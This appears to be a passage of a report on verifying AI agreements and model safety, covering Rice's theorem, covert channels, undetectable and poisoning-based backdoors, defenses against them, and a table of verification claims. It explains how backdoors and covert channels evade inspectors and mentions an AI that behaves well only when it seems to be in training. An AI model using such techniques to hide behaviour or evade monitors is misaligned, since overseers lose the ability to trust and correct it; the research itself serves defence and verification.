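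Checking a prover's location is even harder. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) recounts a 2009 proof that several timing stations can't distinguish an honest prover at a given place from a group of cheaters who are all somewhere else. The proof holds even if the cheaters can't break any encryption. Secure checks are possible if the cheaters can store only a limited amount of data.

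Buhrman and colleagues proved that cheaters who share enough entangled particles (particles with linked quantum states) can defeat any scheme that uses quantum messages to verify location, even though nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. If the cheaters share none, they pass each round of one protocol with a probability of at most about 0.89, so their chance of passing 60 rounds is at most about one in a thousand. An AI agreement that requires chips to stay in registered buildings would also have to assume that cheaters lack some resource, unless inspectors visit the buildings.

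### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't rule out

Some writers argue that verification is impossible for a more general reason. In 1951, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behavior. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none has.

No program can always tell whether another program will ever print a forbidden message. If such a checker existed, it could also tell whether any program P ever finishes, by checking a new program that runs P without showing its output and prints the message if P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every P, whether P finishes.

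*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends Rice's result to idealized recurrent networks. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no procedure can decide any nontrivial alignment property for all AI systems that are as general as an idealized computer. It also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that, in any sufficiently powerful formal framework, some safe systems cannot be proved safe.

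These theorems rule out a universal test, but a verifier usually needs much less. Real models are finite, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. In principle, a verifier could check a property of such a network by trying every input. This is impractical for a language model, which has far too many possible prompts, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

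A verifier can also prove things about particular programs. It is easy to prove that a program will never print "1" if all it does is print "0" and stop, and researchers have produced compact proofs of accuracy for very small models. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant system once the systems are complex enough. Developers could still supply a certificate for a particular system, and inspectors could refuse any system without one. Inspectors would then reject some harmless systems, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a test that makes only that kind of error.

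The theorem also covers only a program's behavior, not its structure, so a verifier can calculate a model's serial depth from its design. In a data center, the verifier usually needs to know what a finite number of chips did in a past month. A complete and trustworthy record would show this, so the difficulty is obtaining one.

### Why covert channels are hard to close

Computer scientists have studied for decades how to stop a program from passing on information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. A verifier who wants to keep the results of a hidden job inside a data center faces much the same problem.

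Even the bill for running the program can carry a message. If the bill can be any whole number of cents up to $1,000, it has about 100,000 possible values and can carry about 17 bits. Rounding it to the nearest $10 leaves about 100 values, or fewer than 7 bits. Lampson thought restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

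Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for a path that nobody meant to carry information, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared computer. A program that could not call any other program would be fully confined, but Lampson considered this impractical. Otherwise, designers have to list and block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. An easier alternative was to limit how much information covert channels could carry. Bounding the unexplained information in a data center's output has the same aim.

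Lampson also required confined programs to be memoryless, because a program that can store data can leak it later. Similarly, a secretly trained model could be kept on a data center's disks and moved out later.

Steven Lipner returned to the problem in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Giving each program an artificial clock that depended only on its own activity might stop it from signaling through delays, but users could still time those delays with a clock outside the computer.

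Computer scientists later defined a standard called noninterference, which a system meets if everything an outsider can observe would be the same without any secret input. Other slides from Purdue University explain why this can be too strict. An encrypted message changes when the secret text changes, so sending it violates noninterference even if nobody without the key can read it.

A weaker standard, nondeducibility, requires only that an outsider can't rule out any possible secret. Suppose a system encrypts a message by flipping each bit with 1% probability. An outsider can read each bit with 99% confidence, but the system still meets the standard because every message remains possible. A verifier who wants to limit leaks therefore has to measure how much an outsider could learn.

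If noninterference held in a data center, a hidden job would have no effect on anything that outsiders could observe. Its results could not get out, but outsiders also could not tell that it had run, so inspectors would depend on observations made inside the building.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is hidden behavior in a model that only certain people know how to trigger. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that screens loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor and sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval. The bank might test the model on thousands of ordinary applications and never find the backdoor.

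Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can detect some backdoors. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For any classifier, a dishonest trainer could produce a backdoored version that differs from the original on some inputs, and no efficient test could find even one of those inputs from the model's answers alone. For certain simple networks, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. These proofs assume that certain problems, including some used in cryptography, are too hard to solve efficiently.

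Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that the 2022 results for testers with full access cover only networks with one hidden layer. They prove a related result for a class of deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models don't have this design. A 2024 result by other researchers covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its methods far from practical.

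In the deep networks, the backdoor lets its owner make a large change to an input with little effect on the output. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is small, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Honest models also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows how to find such pairs, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that knowledge.

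Inspectors might learn more by checking the training than by examining the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove it had followed an agreed algorithm, using random numbers it had not chosen alone. Checks on a data center could then support a claim about a model that inspecting its weights could not establish. This works best if the customer specifies the algorithm and the data. It's much harder if the trainer also supplies the expertise, and an honestly trained model can still behave in ways nobody intended.

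### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

One example is a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add 17 and 25, a user can pick a random number, such as 60, ask the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60, and then ask it to add the results, 77 and −35, which gives 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 1% or less. An attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 17 + 25 would gain almost nothing, because the user never asks that question directly.

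The method works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. They assume nothing about the model, but also show that no such defense works for every kind of data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice, but nobody knows of a comparable structure for the questions people ask a language model.

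*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognize a backdoor trigger as it arrives. An attacker chooses a model, receives a random trigger, and must then change the model's answer to that trigger while altering only a tiny share of its other answers. The defender sees either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases identical.

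Suppose the altered model differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender can collect the altered model's answers to 200,000 random inputs and train a new model on them. There is an 82% chance that none of these answers is altered, so the new model will usually lack the backdoor. If the new model and the altered model disagree about a suspicious input, that input may be the trigger. The defender can repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote.

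The defense fails if 200,000 examples are too few to learn how the original model behaves. The number needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible combination. Even with unlimited computing power, a defender can be confident only if the altered share is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If that dimension were a billion, the theorem would guarantee a reliable defense only if the attacker altered far fewer than one answer in a billion.

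With limited computing power, defense is possible for any class of models that is efficient to learn, but impossible for general circuits of moderate size if certain cryptographic methods for scrambling programs are secure. For decision trees, which answer by following a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can check whether an input follows an unusually long path. Christiano and colleagues hope to find more defenses that examine how a model reaches its answer, since retraining might reproduce the problem.

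The game is meant as an analogy for an AI that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. The positive results may not apply to such an AI, because they rely on an attacker who has to work with a random trigger, and here there is no such attacker. The impossibility result may not apply either, because the developer has the whole training record. In the paper's example with a scrambled program, a defender who had the original secret key could easily find the trigger.

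Backdoors planted only through training examples are easier to reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can teach a model to recognize triggers from labeled examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn to recognize them too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked well and resisted reconstruction. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which a verifier trying to show that no backdoor exists would not have.

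### Sorting the claims

This table sorts negative claims by the evidence for them. The data center examples use the cluster of 100,000 chips over 90 days, and the serial-depth example uses the model with 100 layers.

| Claim | Grounds | Assumptions | What remains possible | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Excluded by capacity.** Data center: no hidden run above 10²⁵ operations. Model: no unwritten chain longer than about 8,600 steps. | Data center: verified work fills at least 97% of chip time. Model: a calculation from its design. | Data center: inspectors know every chip, and no entry contains padding. Model: the design is as declared, and only text returns to the first layer. | Data center: smaller runs, or runs elsewhere. Model: shorter hidden reasoning, or text that people can't interpret. | Data center: sound logic, but no complete system exists. Model: available now to anyone who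 knows the design. |
| **Excluded with a stated probability by sampling.** Data center: less than 1% of chip-hours went to undeclared work. Model: fewer than one prompt in 1,000 causes a given behavior. | Data center: 300 random checks find nothing, a result with a 5% chance if the claim is false. Model: 3,000 random prompts, with the same 5% chance. | Data center: the sample covers all chip-hours, and a check always exposes a bad one. Model: it behaves the same in tests and in use, and testers recognize the behavior. | Data center: smaller diversions. Model: rare triggers. Both: an unlucky sample. | Data center: no trustworthy check of past chip-hours exists. Model: available now. |
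| **Bounded by information flow.** Data center: at most 1,000 unexplained bits leave each second. Model: a saved note of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 17,000 bits to the next conversation. | Data center: taps and reruns. Model: the size of its vocabulary. | Data center: no channel bypasses the taps. Model: its weights stay the same, and nothing but the note carries over. | Data center: work whose results stay inside or fit within the limit. Model: hidden reasoning within a conversation, or a message hidden in the note. | Data center: researchers have tested exact reruns of inference, but nobody has built the full gateway. Model: follows from the design. |
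| **Absent according to a given detector.** Data center: no training with a rhythm that the power detector recognizes. Model: no deception that a given probe recognizes. | Data center: no alarm from the meter. Model: low scores from the probe. | Both: the hidden process resembles those in the detector's tests. | Both: unfamiliar or well-disguised processes. | Data center: tested on simulated power traces. Model: usable now, with error rates measured mainly on planted behavior. |
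| **Absent without qualification.** Data center: the operator runs no hidden job anywhere. Model: no prompt triggers hidden behavior. | Data center: messages can't establish this. Model: a check of every prompt, or a proof that covers them all. | Data center: inspectors would have to know all the operator's hardware and everything it did. Model: they can recognize the behavior in its output. | Data center: hardware that nobody has found. Model: nothing, if the check is complete and correct. | Data center: out of reach. Model: feasible only for very small models. |

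If the checks work, the inspectors' random draw determines a sample's error rate, so a prover can't change it by choosing which chip-hours to misuse. A detector's error rate, however, comes from experiments with particular jobs and disguises, and a prover can look for a job or disguise that the experiments did not include.

Inspectors can combine claims to cover more possibilities. An account of chip time could rule out large training runs, while a limit on outgoing traffic could prevent the export of a model trained in a smaller run. Both claims would fail if the inspectors overlooked a room with 1,000 chips and its own external cable. More checks on the registered chips would not reveal the room, but a search of the building might.
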